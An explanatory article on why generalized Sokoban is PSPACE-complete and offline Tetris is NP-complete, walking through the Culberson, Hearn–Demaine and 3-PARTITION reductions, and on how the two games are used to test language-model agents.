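# The computational hardness of Sokoban and Tetris, and their use as difficulty tests for language-model agents

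## The rules of the two games and the vocabulary of hardness

Sokoban and Tetris are puzzle video games. In Sokoban, which Hiroyuki Imabayashi created in Japan in 1981, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. In Tetris, which Alexey Pajitnov wrote in the Soviet Union a few years later, the player packs falling pieces into rows. Theoretical computer scientists have since proved that both games, when generalized to boards of any size, are among the problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. More recently, researchers have begun testing language models on the games. Some tests ask for a single answer, while others involve language-model agents, which are models that act over many turns and see the result of each action.

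Some researchers cite the proofs as a reason for choosing the games. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) point to Sokoban's formal hardness when they present it as a standard domain for planning in *SokoBench*, a planning test built from Sokoban levels. In *lmgame-Bench*, a suite of six video games, Hu, Huo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite hardness papers to argue that games like these have so many possible positions that a model is very unlikely to have met the test items in its training data. The proofs cover a slightly different game from the one people play, which matters a great deal in judging whether a hardness proof makes a game a good test and whether a vast number of positions keeps models from memorising answers.

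### Sokoban

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor squares, seen from above. Some floor squares are targets, and there are as many targets as boxes. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it to the next square in that direction, if no wall or other box is there. The player can never pull a box. To solve the level, the player must get every box onto a target.

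Levels are easy to write as text. *Level format*, from the documentation of the Sokoban program JSoko, lists the usual symbols as # for a wall, @ for the player, $ for a box, a full stop for a target and * for a box on a target. Solutions are strings of the letters u, d, l and r, capitalized when the move pushes a box. The simplest solvable level is a corridor, #@$.#, and its solution is the single push R. The level below is slightly larger.

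```
start      after L    after u,l  after D
######     ######     ######     ######
#    #     #    #     #@   #     #    #
# $@ #     #$@  #     #$   #     #@   #
#.   #     #.   #     #.   #     #*   #
######     ######     ######     ######
```

The player starts to the right of the box and pushes it left, against the wall and directly above the target. The player then steps up and left to get above the box, and pushes it down to finish the level. The full solution is LulD.

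The level becomes unsolvable if, after the first push, the player walks round below the box instead of above it, and so plays LdlU. The box then ends up in the top left corner, and to free it the player would have to stand inside a wall or pull the box. This is a deadlock, a position from which no sequence of moves can solve the level. The ordinary game continues after a deadlock, so a player may notice the mistake only much later.

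A position is one arrangement of the player and boxes, and the set of all positions in a level is its state space. The level above has 12 floor squares and one box, so it has at most 12 × 11 = 132 positions. A level with 50 floor squares and ten boxes has at most about 411 billion.

### Tetris

*Tetris is Hard, Even to Approximate* (Demaine, Hohenberger and Liben-Nowell, 2008) sets out the rules of Tetris carefully because its proof depends on them. The board is typically 20 rows high and 10 columns wide. Each piece is made of four squares and has one of seven shapes. Pieces appear one at a time at the top and fall, and the player can rotate a piece and slide it sideways until it comes to rest. When a piece completes a row, that row disappears and everything above it drops one row. The player loses when filled squares block a new piece from entering the board.

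In the arcade game, a random generator picks the pieces, the player usually sees only the next one in advance, and play continues until the player loses. The proof by Demaine and colleagues uses a version they call offline Tetris, in which the list of pieces is finite and the player knows all of it from the start. The board may begin partly filled. Reaction time does not matter, because the player may make any number of slides and rotations before a piece drops a row, though the proof also holds under a stricter limit. Offline Tetris is closer to a chess problem than to an arcade game, and *Games* magazine has printed Tetris puzzles of this kind.

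Demaine and colleagues study offline Tetris, in which the player knows the full sequence of pieces in advance. Their intuition is that knowing the future can only make Tetris easier, so if the offline game is hard, the ordinary game should be hard too. This is reasonable, but an arcade player aims to do well against random pieces rather than to play one known list perfectly.

### Yes-or-no questions on boards of any size

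Complexity theory, the branch of computer science behind the proofs, mostly studies decision problems, which are families of yes-or-no questions. For Sokoban, the question is whether any sequence of moves puts every box in a given level on a target. For Tetris, it can be whether the player can clear at least *k* rows with a given board and list of pieces. A single case, such as the small level above, is called an instance. Its input size is the amount of text needed to write it down, which is roughly the number of squares, plus the number of pieces in Tetris. Yes-or-no questions can also be used to find a maximum, because anyone who can answer the Tetris question for every *k* can find the largest number of rows the player can clear.

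Theorists then let the board grow without limit, because on a board of fixed size the problem becomes easy in a technical sense. A 20-by-10 board has 200 squares, each filled or empty, and so at most 2²⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁶⁰. After each piece, a program could list every pattern that play can reach, with the best score for each. The list never outgrows that limit, so twice as many pieces mean at most about twice as much work. Demaine and colleagues mention a method of this type as their reason for generalising the board. No real computer could hold such a list, but theorists measure only how work grows with input size, and on a fixed board the limit is a constant. When the board can grow, the limit grows with it. A hardness theorem is then about the hardest levels of each size as size increases, and not about any particular level.

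### P, NP and PSPACE

A decision problem is in P if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Checking whether two members of a club share a birthday is in P because it can be done by comparing every pair, and a club twice as large needs only about four times as many comparisons. Exponential growth is much faster, since a method that takes 2ⁿ steps doubles its work with each item added. For *n* = 50, *n*² is 2,500 and 2ⁿ is more than a quadrillion.

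NP is the class of decision problems in which every "yes" has evidence that is quick to check. Suppose that a group of friends orders one large pizza. Each friend names three wishes, such as olives, ham and no onions, and is content if at least one of them comes true. Is there a pizza that contents everybody? Given a proposed pizza, anyone can check it by going once down the list of friends. Finding one seems much harder. Ten toppings allow 1,024 pizzas, and each further topping doubles the number. (NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not for "not polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP.)

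PSPACE is the class of decision problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose two of the friends now take turns choosing the toppings, in a fixed order, one trying to satisfy everybody and the other trying to prevent it, and we ask whether the first can always succeed. A single pizza is no longer evidence for "yes", because the first friend needs a reply to every choice the second might make. But a very patient person could find the answer on one sheet of paper by working through one run of choices, noting the outcome, erasing the rest and starting on the next. This takes exponential time but very little paper. PSPACE contains all of NP, since the same method can be used to try every pizza in the simpler puzzle.

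Offline Tetris is in NP because a record of a successful game is short enough to check. Demaine and colleagues count four orientations of a piece at each square of the board, plus a final state at rest, so a piece that never repeats a state passes through at most 801 states on the usual board. A checker can therefore replay the whole game quickly. A Sokoban solution, however, may be so long that just reading it would take exponential time. The game is still in PSPACE because a position takes up no more space than the board.

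### Reduction, hardness and completeness

A reduction efficiently translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, suppose a college must fit its exams into three time slots so that no student has two exams at once, and a host must seat guests at three tables so that no two enemies sit together. To translate the exam problem into the seating problem, each exam becomes a guest, and two guests are enemies whenever some student takes both exams. Every good seating plan then gives a good timetable, with tables as time slots, and vice versa. A fast method for seating therefore gives a fast method for timetabling, so seating is at least as hard as timetabling. To prove that a game is hard, one must likewise translate a problem already known to be hard into the game, because translating the game into a hard problem does not show that the game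 itself is hard.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also lies in NP. The ordinary pizza puzzle, formally called 3-SAT, is NP-complete. The version with two rival choosers is NP-hard because it includes the ordinary puzzle as the special case in which the second chooser controls only toppings that nobody has mentioned, but nobody has shown that it belongs to NP. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes 3-SAT as the prototype from which theorists derive the other NP-complete problems. Reductions chain together, so translating a known NP-complete problem into another problem shows that the second is NP-hard. Richard Karp, in *P Versus NP*, traces this technique to Stephen Cook's 1971 paper on satisfiability, the more general form of 3-SAT, and to his own 1972 paper. Researchers have since applied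 it to thousands of problems.

Similarly, a problem is PSPACE-complete if it lies in PSPACE and every problem in PSPACE reduces to it. One example is the pizza with rival choosers, formally the problem of quantified Boolean formulas. Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete. Hearn and Demaine's *PSPACE-Completeness of Sliding-Block Puzzles and Other Problems* starts from quantified Boolean formulas and shows that this holds even without fixed walls inside the level. Offline Tetris is NP-complete, and the proof starts from an NP-complete puzzle about sorting numbers into groups of three with equal sums. Monti and colleagues call Sokoban both NP-hard and PSPACE-complete, which is correct but redundant, since every PSPACE-complete problem is NP-hard.

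### What is proved and what is assumed

These completeness results are theorems, but they do not prove that either game lacks a fast general method. For Tetris, that conclusion also requires that P differs from NP, which almost all specialists believe but nobody has proved. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer either way. Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science* calls that sum far too low, because the right kind of answer would break most online security. If P equals NP, offline Tetris has a polynomial-time method. Sokoban might still lack one, because PSPACE could be larger than NP. PSPACE is commonly believed to be larger, but this is also unproved, and theorists cannot even rule out that P equals PSPACE.

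In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential-time hypothesis, which states that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero, where *n* is the number of variables (toppings, in the example). In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by its AI, that the hypothesis is false. According to Computational Complexity, the new method's running time has an exponent of order *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*), which grows a little more slowly than *n*. The running time still grows much faster than any polynomial, so the question of whether P equals NP remains open, and both completeness theorems still hold.

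The refutation has no practical effect for now. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's settings that it amounts to trying every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. But the refutation does affect how people can describe the games. Nobody had ever proved that Tetris "takes exponential time", and people who say it does can no longer cite the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) as support.

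### How a language model plays

Language models produce text and take in text, and in many cases images, so someone has to convert the board into text or an image and the model's reply into moves. The board may be a screenshot, a grid of symbols or a list of coordinates such as "Box at (2,3)". Many current models write reasoning tokens before they answer. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and reasoning tokens are in effect the model's working notes, so their number roughly measures how much the model computes.

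In single-answer play, the model must give the whole solution at once. Monti and colleagues test models this way, with no feedback and a limit of 32,768 tokens for notes and answer combined. The model has to track every intermediate position itself, and one miscounted square can make all the later moves wrong.

In turn-by-turn play, the model gives one or a few moves, software carries them out, and the model receives the new board. *CAST* (2026), which trains agents with the help of game-solving programs, allows one move per turn in Sokoban. The agent receives the board as a grid with coordinates, along with the number of steps left, and can see everything earlier in the game. After an invalid or ineffective move, it also gets a short correction. The attempt ends when the agent solves the level, runs out of turns or reaches a deadlock. Hu and colleagues' training experiments use small levels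 with a single box and allow up to five moves per reply and ten in all.

Turn-by-turn play spares the model most of the work of tracking the board, but the model still has to look ahead because a bad push is not undone. How much it must work out for itself also depends on the prompt. The prompt in *MAGE* (2026), another training method for agents, contains the rules, a request for the next few moves and a warning not to push boxes into corners.

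## Sokoban: pushing boxes can simulate a computer

Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means that it lies in PSPACE (the upper bound) and that every problem in PSPACE reduces to it (the lower bound). The upper bound has a short proof that works for almost any puzzle of this kind. The lower bound is harder to prove, and its proof relies on the fact that a player can ruin a level with a single push.

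### Why a modest amount of memory is enough

A level with *m* floor squares has at most *m* × 2ᵐ positions, and storing one takes about *m* bits. A program that always guessed the right next move could store just the current position, overwrite it after each move, and stop when every box is on a target. Because it would keep no record of its path, a very long solution would need no extra memory.

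Real programs cannot guess like this. Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that if a guessing program can solve a problem with a polynomial amount of memory, an ordinary program can too. Hearn and Demaine use this theorem to remove the guessing.

The program searches for halfway points. Suppose we want to know whether the player can get from position A to position B in at most 1,024 moves. If so, the player can reach some position M from A in at most 512 moves, and B from M in at most 512 more. The program tries every possible M. For each one, it checks the first half of the journey, erases its working, and checks the second half in the same memory. It splits each half in the same way until only single moves remain, which it checks against the rules. At any moment it stores only one halfway position for each round of halving. A shortest solution never repeats a position, so it has fewer than *m*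 × 2ᵐ moves, and slightly more than *m* rounds of halving are enough. The total memory is therefore roughly *m*² bits.

Savitch's method saves memory but can be extremely slow. The level with 12 floor squares shown earlier has at most 132 positions, so eight rounds of halving are enough, and the program never holds more than eight halfway positions at once. But it might check single moves about 2 × 10¹⁹ times, whereas a program that lists the positions it has reached would finish after at most 132 entries. The method is impractical for solving Sokoban, but it proves that the game belongs to PSPACE.

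### Culberson's computer made of boxes

Dorit Dor and Uri Zwick took the first step towards the lower bound by proving that Sokoban is NP-hard, in a paper that circulated as a preprint before its publication in 1999. They also proved that a modified version of the game is PSPACE-complete. According to *Motion planning with pull moves* (Ritt, 2010), each box in that version covers two squares, and the player can push two boxes at once or pull one. Ordinary Sokoban was now known to be at least as hard as the pizza puzzle with a single chooser, but it was still unknown whether it was as hard as the version with rivals.

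*Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (Culberson, 1997) shows how to build a computer inside a Sokoban level. The computer is a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that visits one cell at a time. The machine also has a small number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table lists which symbol to write, which way to move the head and which state comes next. Some states end the run, and one of these means "yes". If the tape has a fixed length, the machine has limited memory, and deciding whether it ever answers "yes" is PSPACE-complete almost by definition. Culberson's level has a solution exactly when the machine answers "yes", so deciding whether a Sokoban level can be solved is at least as hard.

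The level consists of corridors and gadgets, which are small pieces of board that the player can use only in a prescribed way. The simplest gadget lets the player through in one direction only. Culberson credits it to Stephen Sabey, and one version looks like this:

```
arriving    after R,u,r,r,d    after L
#####       #####              #####
#   #       #   #              #   #
@*  #        .$@#               *@ #
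## ##       ## ##              ## ##
```

A player who arrives from the left pushes the box one square to the right, walks around it through the upper row, pushes it back onto its target and leaves at the bottom. A player who arrives from the bottom can only push the box into the left corridor, where it blocks the way. Boxes cannot travel between gadgets because they get stuck at bends in the connecting corridors.

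Another gadget, the reverser, contains two boxes and changes direction each time the player crosses it. Crossing it once leaves its boxes off their targets, so the player must eventually cross back.

Culberson uses these parts to build a door called the pass-reset device. While the door is closed, its boxes are on their targets and the player cannot get through. To open it, the player enters by a side entrance, moves the boxes and goes back out the same way, through a reverser. The player can then pass through from the main entrance, but only by pushing the boxes back onto their targets, which closes the door again. Whether the door is open or closed depends on what the player did earlier, so it works as one bit of memory.

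The player acts as the head of the Turing machine. Each cell of the tape has one door for every symbol, and only the door for the current symbol is open. The corridor by which the player enters a cell represents the state of the machine. The player can continue only through the open door, which closes behind them and so erases the symbol. The door leads to a corridor that belongs to exactly one combination of state and symbol. There, the player can open one symbol door, which writes a new symbol, and must open a door that leads to the next cell in the correct new state.

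Two problems remain. The corridors have to cross each other on a flat board, and Culberson's crossing is by far the most complicated gadget in the proof. The player can also cheat by leaving cells without writing new symbols. All the doors there then stay closed, with their boxes on their targets, and the level might count as solved even though the machine never answered "yes". To prevent this, Culberson places one box off its target in a corridor that the player can reach only once the machine has answered "yes". From the same corridor, the player can go round and close any doors that are still open.

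The number of moves in the solution grows in proportion to the input length plus the number of steps the machine takes. Culberson also points out that on an infinite board, even with only finitely many boxes off their targets, no program could determine for every level whether it can be solved, because it would have to solve the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops).

These levels look very different from the ones people play. In Culberson's solutions, no box is ever more than one or two pushes from its target. In popular levels, the player usually has to push scattered boxes some distance to a storage area that contains all the targets. Culberson left open how hard the game would be if the targets always had to form one connected area, so the theorem gives little information about popular levels.

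### Constraint logic

Hearn and Demaine found a simpler proof by putting an intermediate problem, nondeterministic constraint logic, between quantified Boolean formulas and Sokoban. Once they had shown that this problem is PSPACE-complete, they could also translate it into other puzzles, including sliding blocks and Rush Hour.

Constraint logic is played on a graph, a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). Each edge points towards one of its two ends and has weight 1 or 2. At every vertex, the edges that point inward must have a total weight of at least 2. A move reverses a single edge and is legal only if every vertex still satisfies this rule afterwards. Deciding whether some sequence of legal moves reverses a particular edge is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether the player can get from one complete arrangement of directions to another.

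Two kinds of vertex are enough, and both behave like logic gates:

- An AND vertex has two edges of weight 1 and one of weight 2. When the heavy edge points outward, the vertex depends on the two light edges, and both must point inward to reach a total of 2. The heavy edge can therefore point outward only if both light edges point inward.
- An OR vertex has three edges of weight 2. Any one of them satisfies the vertex by itself, so an edge can point outward as long as at least one of the others points inward.

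Unlike the gates in an electronic circuit, these vertices allow a signal to pass but don't force it to. When both light edges of an AND vertex point inward, the player may reverse the heavy edge but doesn't have to. There is also no NOT gate, so Hearn and Demaine give each variable two output edges, one for "true" and one for "false", only one of which can point outward at a time.

The example of two rivals putting together a pizza illustrates the translation from quantified formulas. The graph contains a row of vertex groups, one for each topping, in the order the toppings are chosen. Each group has a latch, a small subgraph that stores "on" or "off" and that the player can lock. A signal enters at the left end and travels right, and the player locks each topping's latch along the way. The last group connects to a network of AND and OR vertices that tests the finished pizza. OR vertices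 test whether at least one of a friend's wishes has come true, and AND vertices combine the results for all the friends. If all the friends are satisfied, a second signal can travel back to the left.

If the friend who wants to satisfy everybody chooses the topping, the returning signal passes through, since one good choice is enough. If the rival chooses it, the signal must arrive twice. The first time, with the topping off, the player can set an extra latch that records the success. The player must then undo the moves made further to the right, switch the topping on and obtain the returning signal again before it can pass to the left. The signal leaves the left end of the row if and only if the friend can succeed against every choice the rival might make.

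The edges in such a graph may cross, which makes the graph harder to build on a flat board. Hearn and Demaine replace each crossing with a small graph of AND and OR vertices that has the same effect and contains no crossings, so the Sokoban construction doesn't need an arrangement of boxes that lets two edges cross.

### AND and OR gadgets made of boxes

Hearn and Demaine turn the graph into a Sokoban level by using box positions to represent the directions of edges. In the AND gadget, moving box A one square left makes the first light edge point inward, and moving box B one square up does the same for the second. Moving box C one square left makes the heavy edge point outward. The gadget must therefore allow C to move only after A and B have both moved.

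The player can push C too early but can then never bring it back. To push C back to the right, the player has to stand on the empty square to its left, and can reach that square only if A and B have both moved. The OR gadget works the same way, except that moving either A or B opens a gap wide enough for the player to get behind C.

Strings of boxes along a thick wall connect the gadgets. To pass a signal along a string, the player has to move the boxes in order, each into the space the previous one left. A player who breaks the order leaves two boxes side by side against the wall, where neither can move again. Other small gadgets let a string turn a corner or shift its alignment. One of them also lets the player walk across a string and so reach every side of every vertex.

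The walls are made of boxes too, so the result holds even without fixed walls. When four boxes form a two-by-two square, the player cannot push any of them. Pushing a box towards its neighbour fails because the neighbour blocks it, and to push it the other way the player would have to stand where the neighbour is.

So far this shows only that some pushes are impossible to undo. The proof also needs these pushes to make the level unsolvable, and for this Hearn and Demaine use the fact that constraint logic is reversible. After any legal move, the player can legally turn the same edge back. The level copies the graph, so the player can also undo any push that corresponds to a legal move by pushing the box from the other side. Hearn and Demaine place a target on every square that holds a box in the desired final arrangement, including the boxes in the walls. If the level has a solution, the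 player could go back from the solved position to the start by undoing every push. No solution therefore contains a push that the player cannot undo, and making such a push, though legal in Sokoban, leads to a deadlock.

Deadlocks therefore serve the same purpose in Sokoban as the weight rule does in constraint logic. A level designer cannot prevent the player from pushing a box that is free to move, and can only ensure that the push makes the level unsolvable. Culberson's proof uses the same method.

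### Solutions too long to write out

The construction also produces levels with very long solutions. Each topping the rival chooses forces the player to go through the rest of the row twice, so with *n* such toppings the player must test a finished pizza at least 2ⁿ times. The level's size still grows only polynomially with the size of the formula.

*An exponential construction for Sokoban* (Potma, 2018) gives a more direct example, based on an earlier design by John Hoffman that lacked a proof. The level is a chain of *N* identical rooms. Each room has an entrance, an exit to the next room and a side exit that leads back to the start of the chain. The first time the player enters a room, the exit to the next room is closed. The player can only move a box, which makes the room ready, and leave through the side exit. On the next visit the player can pass through to the next room, but has to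 put the box back along the way, so the room is no longer ready.

For three rooms the shortest solution goes as follows, with 1 for a room that is ready and 0 for one that is not.

| Visit to the start | Rooms 1, 2, 3 | What the player does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 0 | makes room 1 ready |
| 2 | 1 0 0 | passes room 1, makes room 2 ready |
| 3 | 0 1 0 | makes room 1 ready |
| 4 | 1 1 0 | passes rooms 1 and 2, makes room 3 ready |
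| 5 | 0 0 1 | makes room 1 ready |
| 6 | 1 0 1 | passes room 1, makes room 2 ready |
| 7 | 0 1 1 | makes room 1 ready |
| 8 | 1 1 1 | passes all three rooms and pushes the last box |

The rooms count from 0 to 7 in binary, with the ones digit on the left. Potma proves by induction that a chain of *N* rooms needs at least 2ᴺ visits. To get past a new room at the end of the chain, the player must enter it twice, and must get through all the earlier rooms each time, so each extra room doubles the number of visits. Potma checked how a single room behaves with a model checker, a program that explores every position a small system can reach.

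At the start of such a level, only one box is off its target, and it is behind the last room. With 60 rooms, a player who made a million visits to the start every second would need more than 36,000 years to reach that box. With 15 rooms, the player needs 32,768 visits, the same number as the token limit in Monti and colleagues' test. Each visit involves a long walk, so listing the moves would take far more tokens than the limit allows. Levels with only a few boxes cannot have solutions of this kind, because they have too few positions.

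The obvious argument for placing Sokoban in NP fails because a solution can be too long to serve as a short certificate, meaning evidence that is quick to check. Other kinds of short certificate may still exist. Potma's levels have one, since the induction is a short proof that all of them are solvable. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026), a paper on generating solvable levels, therefore goes a little too far when it contrasts Sokoban with Sudoku and concludes that a solvable level has no short certificate. To show that some solvable levels have none of any kind, one would have to prove that NP differs from PSPACE.

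### The same moves with a different goal

Theorists have also studied games in which the player moves as in Sokoban but only has to reach a marked square, and the boxes may end up anywhere. They call the game Push-1F if the board has fixed walls and Push-1 if it has none. The 1 means that the player can push only one box at a time.

Reaching a square is a simpler goal than placing every box, but it made the hardness proofs more difficult. In Sokoban, a box stuck in a corner usually makes the level unsolvable. In Push-1F, where the player only has to reach a square, a stuck box does no harm and may even help. *Pushing Blocks via Checkable Gadgets* (Ani, Chung and colleagues, 2024) shows a simple one-way passage that fails for this reason. The player can push the box into a corner on the way through, which leaves the passage permanently open in both directions.

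Ani and colleagues solve this problem by making the player go through every gadget again after the main part of the level, along special paths that are passable only if the player has not broken the gadget. A player who has broken one gets stuck on this final tour and never reaches the marked square. With this method they proved that Push-1F is PSPACE-complete. They first presented the result at a conference in 2022, and the full version dates from 2024.

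*Pushing Blocks without Fixed Walls via Checkable Gizmos* (Brunner, Chung and colleagues, 2025, under the group name MIT Hardness Group) proves that Push-1 is PSPACE-complete. This had been an open question for 25 years. Replacing the fixed walls in the Push-1F proof with two-by-two squares of boxes does not work, because the corridors in a central gadget are too close together to leave room for thicker walls. Brunner, Chung and colleagues therefore went back to constraint logic. They built new AND and OR gadgets, each with three boxes that the player can move in normal use, and added a final tour that is possible only if the player has used the gadgets properly.

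At almost the same time, DeStefano and Liang (2025) independently proved the same theorem in *Push-1 is PSPACE-complete, and the automated verification of motion planning gadgets*. They use doors that close after each passage, and they track whether the player is pushing a box from one gadget into the next. They kept finding loopholes in their own designs because very similar arrangements of boxes can allow completely different moves, so they wrote a program, Gadgeteer, to verify that each arrangement behaves exactly as the proof requires.

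Other researchers have had the same trouble. Potma found that Hoffman's original room contained an unintended shortcut that halved the number of trips. Ani and colleagues report that a 2002 paper claimed a result for players who can push any number of boxes, but its gadgets seem to work only when that number has a specific limit. There is less reason to worry about Sokoban itself, because Culberson's proof and Hearn and Demaine's proof reach the same theorem by quite different constructions.

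Older tables can give the impression that Push-1 and Push-1F were settled much earlier than they were. Ritt's 2010 table lists Push-1 twice. With the goal of reaching a square, it is listed as only NP-hard, which was the best result at the time. With the goal of placing the boxes, it is listed as PSPACE-complete and credited to Hearn and Demaine, but that version is Sokoban without fixed walls, not the game settled in 2025. The table also lists the games with fixed walls and the goal of reaching a square as PSPACE-complete for a player who can push *k* boxes, without excluding *k* = 1. The source for that entry is the same 2002 paper, but the abstract on co-author Demaine's website gives the result only for *k* of 2 or more.

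| Game | Fixed walls | Goal | Who proved it PSPACE-complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | yes | boxes on targets | Culberson, 1997 |
| Sokoban without walls | no | boxes on targets | Hearn and Demaine |
| Push-1F | yes | player reaches a square | Ani and colleagues, 2022 (full version 2024) |
| Push-1 | no | player reaches a square | Brunner and colleagues and, independently, DeStefano and Liang, 2025 |

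The complexity of one main version, Push-\*, was still unresolved in August 2025. In Push-\*, the player can push any number of boxes at once and there are no fixed walls. It is NP-hard, but nobody had shown whether it belongs to NP or is PSPACE-complete. *PSPACE-completeness of Pulling Blocks to Reach a Goal* (Ani, Asif and colleagues, 2020) proved that games in which the player pulls boxes instead of pushing them are also PSPACE-complete when there are fixed walls. In the paper's gadgets, a player who breaks the rules of constraint logic ends up trapped behind the boxes.

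## Tetris: a packing problem hidden in falling pieces

Offline Tetris, in which the player knows the list of pieces in advance and starts with a partly filled board, is NP-complete. Demaine and colleagues first proved this in 2002 for four goals: clearing as many rows as possible, clearing four rows at once (a "tetris") as often as possible, placing as many pieces as possible before losing, and keeping the stack as low as possible. The proof converts a puzzle about adding numbers into a board with deep, narrow shafts that the pieces can fill exactly only if the puzzle has a solution.

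The problem is in NP because a checker can quickly replay a record of the game. The record stays short because the player can leave out any moves that return a piece to an earlier square and orientation. The same check works for all four goals.

### Dividing numbers into triples

The proof of hardness starts from a problem called 3-PARTITION. An instance consists of a target *T* and 3*s* whole numbers that add up to *sT*, each larger than *T*/4 and smaller than *T*/2. The question is whether the numbers can be divided into *s* groups that each add up to *T*. Any two of the numbers add up to less than *T* and any four add up to more, so every group must contain exactly three.

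The numbers 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8 add up to 40, so a target of 20 requires two groups of three. This split is possible because 6 + 6 + 8 and 6 + 7 + 7 both make 20. The numbers 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 9 also add up to 40, but they can't be split this way. The 9 would need two other numbers that add up to 11, and the smallest pair makes 12.

The Tetris proof relies on 3-PARTITION staying NP-complete even when its numbers are written in tally marks. Tetris has only seven piece shapes, so the proof has to represent a large number with many pieces rather than one large piece. A thirty-digit number would need more pieces than any computer could list, so the translation would no longer be efficient. Because 3-PARTITION is hard even in tally marks, the proof only has to handle numbers small enough to avoid this.

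### The board and the pieces

The original proof used shafts with three open columns and needed a long case analysis. Breukelaar, Hoogeboom and Kosters found a much simpler construction in *Tetris is Hard, Made Easy*, and the two groups published a joint paper in 2004. In the joint version, the board has one shaft, or bucket, for each group of numbers. The drawing on the left below shows the bottom 15 rows of a bucket, with # for a filled square. Two columns are open almost all the way down. The third is mostly filled, but every five rows it has a gap two squares high, called a notch.

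```
empty bucket     after the number 1
...#             ...#
...#             ...#
..##             ..##
..##             F.##
..##             F.##
...#             FEE#
...#             FEE#
..##             DD##
..##             DD##
..##             CC##
...#             CBB#
...#             CBB#
..##             AA##
#.##             #A##
#.##             #A##
```

Players name the seven shapes after the letters they resemble: I, J, L, O, S, T and Z. In the joint paper, a number *a* becomes one L, then the group O, J, O repeated *a* times, and finally an O and an I. The drawing on the right shows the six pieces for the number 1, labelled A to F in order of arrival.

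The L (A) drops into the gap at the bottom and levels the floor just below a notch. The player lets the first O (B) fall to this floor and slides it one column to the right, into the notch. The J (C) fills the space beside the O and hooks over it, and another O (D) levels the floor just below the next notch. For larger numbers, the player repeats B, C and D. Finally, an O (E) goes into a notch and the I (F) stands upright beside it, two squares taller than its surroundings. The top of the pile now has the same shape as the bottom of the empty bucket, so the L that begins another number fits there. A number *a* takes up *a* + 1 notches and 5*a* + 5 rows.

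To the right of the buckets are three columns that form a lock. Their top four rows look like this, and the lowest pattern continues down to the floor:

```
...
#.#
##.
##.
```

Every row has an empty square in the lock, so no row can clear until a piece lands there. Only a downward-pointing T fits into the opening without sticking out at the top. The list contains a single T, which arrives after all the pieces for the numbers and one more L for each bucket. When the T lands, the top two rows clear and a shaft one square wide opens along the right edge. The remaining pieces are all I's, which the player drops upright into this shaft, each clearing four rows.

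### Six numbers as a game of Tetris

For the numbers 6, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, the board has 11 columns. The player must clear 118 rows, and some empty rows above them leave room to turn and move pieces.

| Number | Pieces | Rows of a bucket | Notches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21 | 35 | 7 |
| 7 | 24 | 40 | 8 |
| 8 | 27 | 45 | 9 |

Each of the two buckets has 23 notches. The player can put 6, 6 and 8 into one, which uses 7 + 7 + 9 = 23 notches, and 6, 7 and 7 into the other, which uses 7 + 8 + 8 = 23. Both buckets are then full to row 115, with the left column of each two squares higher. An extra L in each fills them to row 118. The T clears two rows, and 29 I pieces clear the other 116. The list has 170 pieces, which cover 680 squares, exactly as many as were empty in the 118 rows at the start.

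Suppose the player instead puts 6, 6 and 7 into one bucket and 6, 7 and 8 into the other. The first bucket has a notch left over, and the second would need 120 rows, so some piece sticks out above row 118. The list has no spare pieces, so every square filled above that row leaves one empty below it, and the player can no longer clear the board. With 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 9, every way of dividing the numbers underfills one bucket and overfills the other, so the player can never clear the board.

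The player's only real decision is which bucket to put each number in. Six numbers and two buckets allow 64 combinations, which are easy to search, but 30 numbers and ten buckets allow 10³⁰.

### Why the pieces of a number stay together

The proof must also show that a player can't split a number between two buckets, even though the pieces arrive separately. After the L lands, only one bucket has a level floor. In the others, the gap in the middle column is still open at the bottom. An O is two squares wide, so wherever it lands in one of those buckets, it covers the gap and leaves a hole that no piece can reach. Demaine and colleagues also check every placement of the other pieces. Nearly all create a hole, or a space of the wrong length that only I pieces could enter. One causes a less obvious problem, leaving two squares that can't both be filled because filling either shuts off the other.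 As in Sokoban, the game allows these bad moves, but the player can't repair the damage afterward.

All the pieces of a number must therefore follow its L into the same bucket. Breukelaar and colleagues then count notches. Each bucket has *T* + 3 notches, and a number *n* fills *n* + 1 of them. Two numbers would have to add up to *T* + 1 to fill a bucket, but any two add up to less than *T*, and four would have to add up to *T* − 1, but any four add up to more than *T*. So each bucket holds three numbers that add up to *T*, and any game that clears the board gives a solution to the number puzzle.

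The proof still holds under many changes to the rules, including several ways of rotating pieces, boards of unlimited height, and a limit of one slide or turn before a piece drops another row.

### Why even a rough answer is hard to find

The same board also shows that keeping the stack low is hard, because the player can stay within the bottom 118 rows only if the triples work. For the goal of maximizing four-row clears, Demaine and colleagues add four rows underneath, each with one empty square that the rows above block, and one more I piece at the end of the list. In the example, the player can then make 30 four-row clears if the triples work and at most 29 otherwise.

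The proof that survival is hard adds a large, almost empty reservoir under the board, behind a second lock that needs a second T. After that T comes a long run of O pieces, just enough to fill the reservoir. A player who has cleared the upper board opens the lock and has room for all of them. Otherwise the reservoir stays shut, and the O pieces pile up above it. The full board has an odd number of columns, and an O fills two squares in each row it touches, so O pieces alone can't complete an empty row. They may complete some of the existing rows, but the player soon loses.

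This construction also shows that the best possible result is hard to approximate. The reservoir can be far bigger than everything above it, so a perfect player either places the whole list or loses early. Even a very rough estimate would therefore reveal the answer to the number puzzle.

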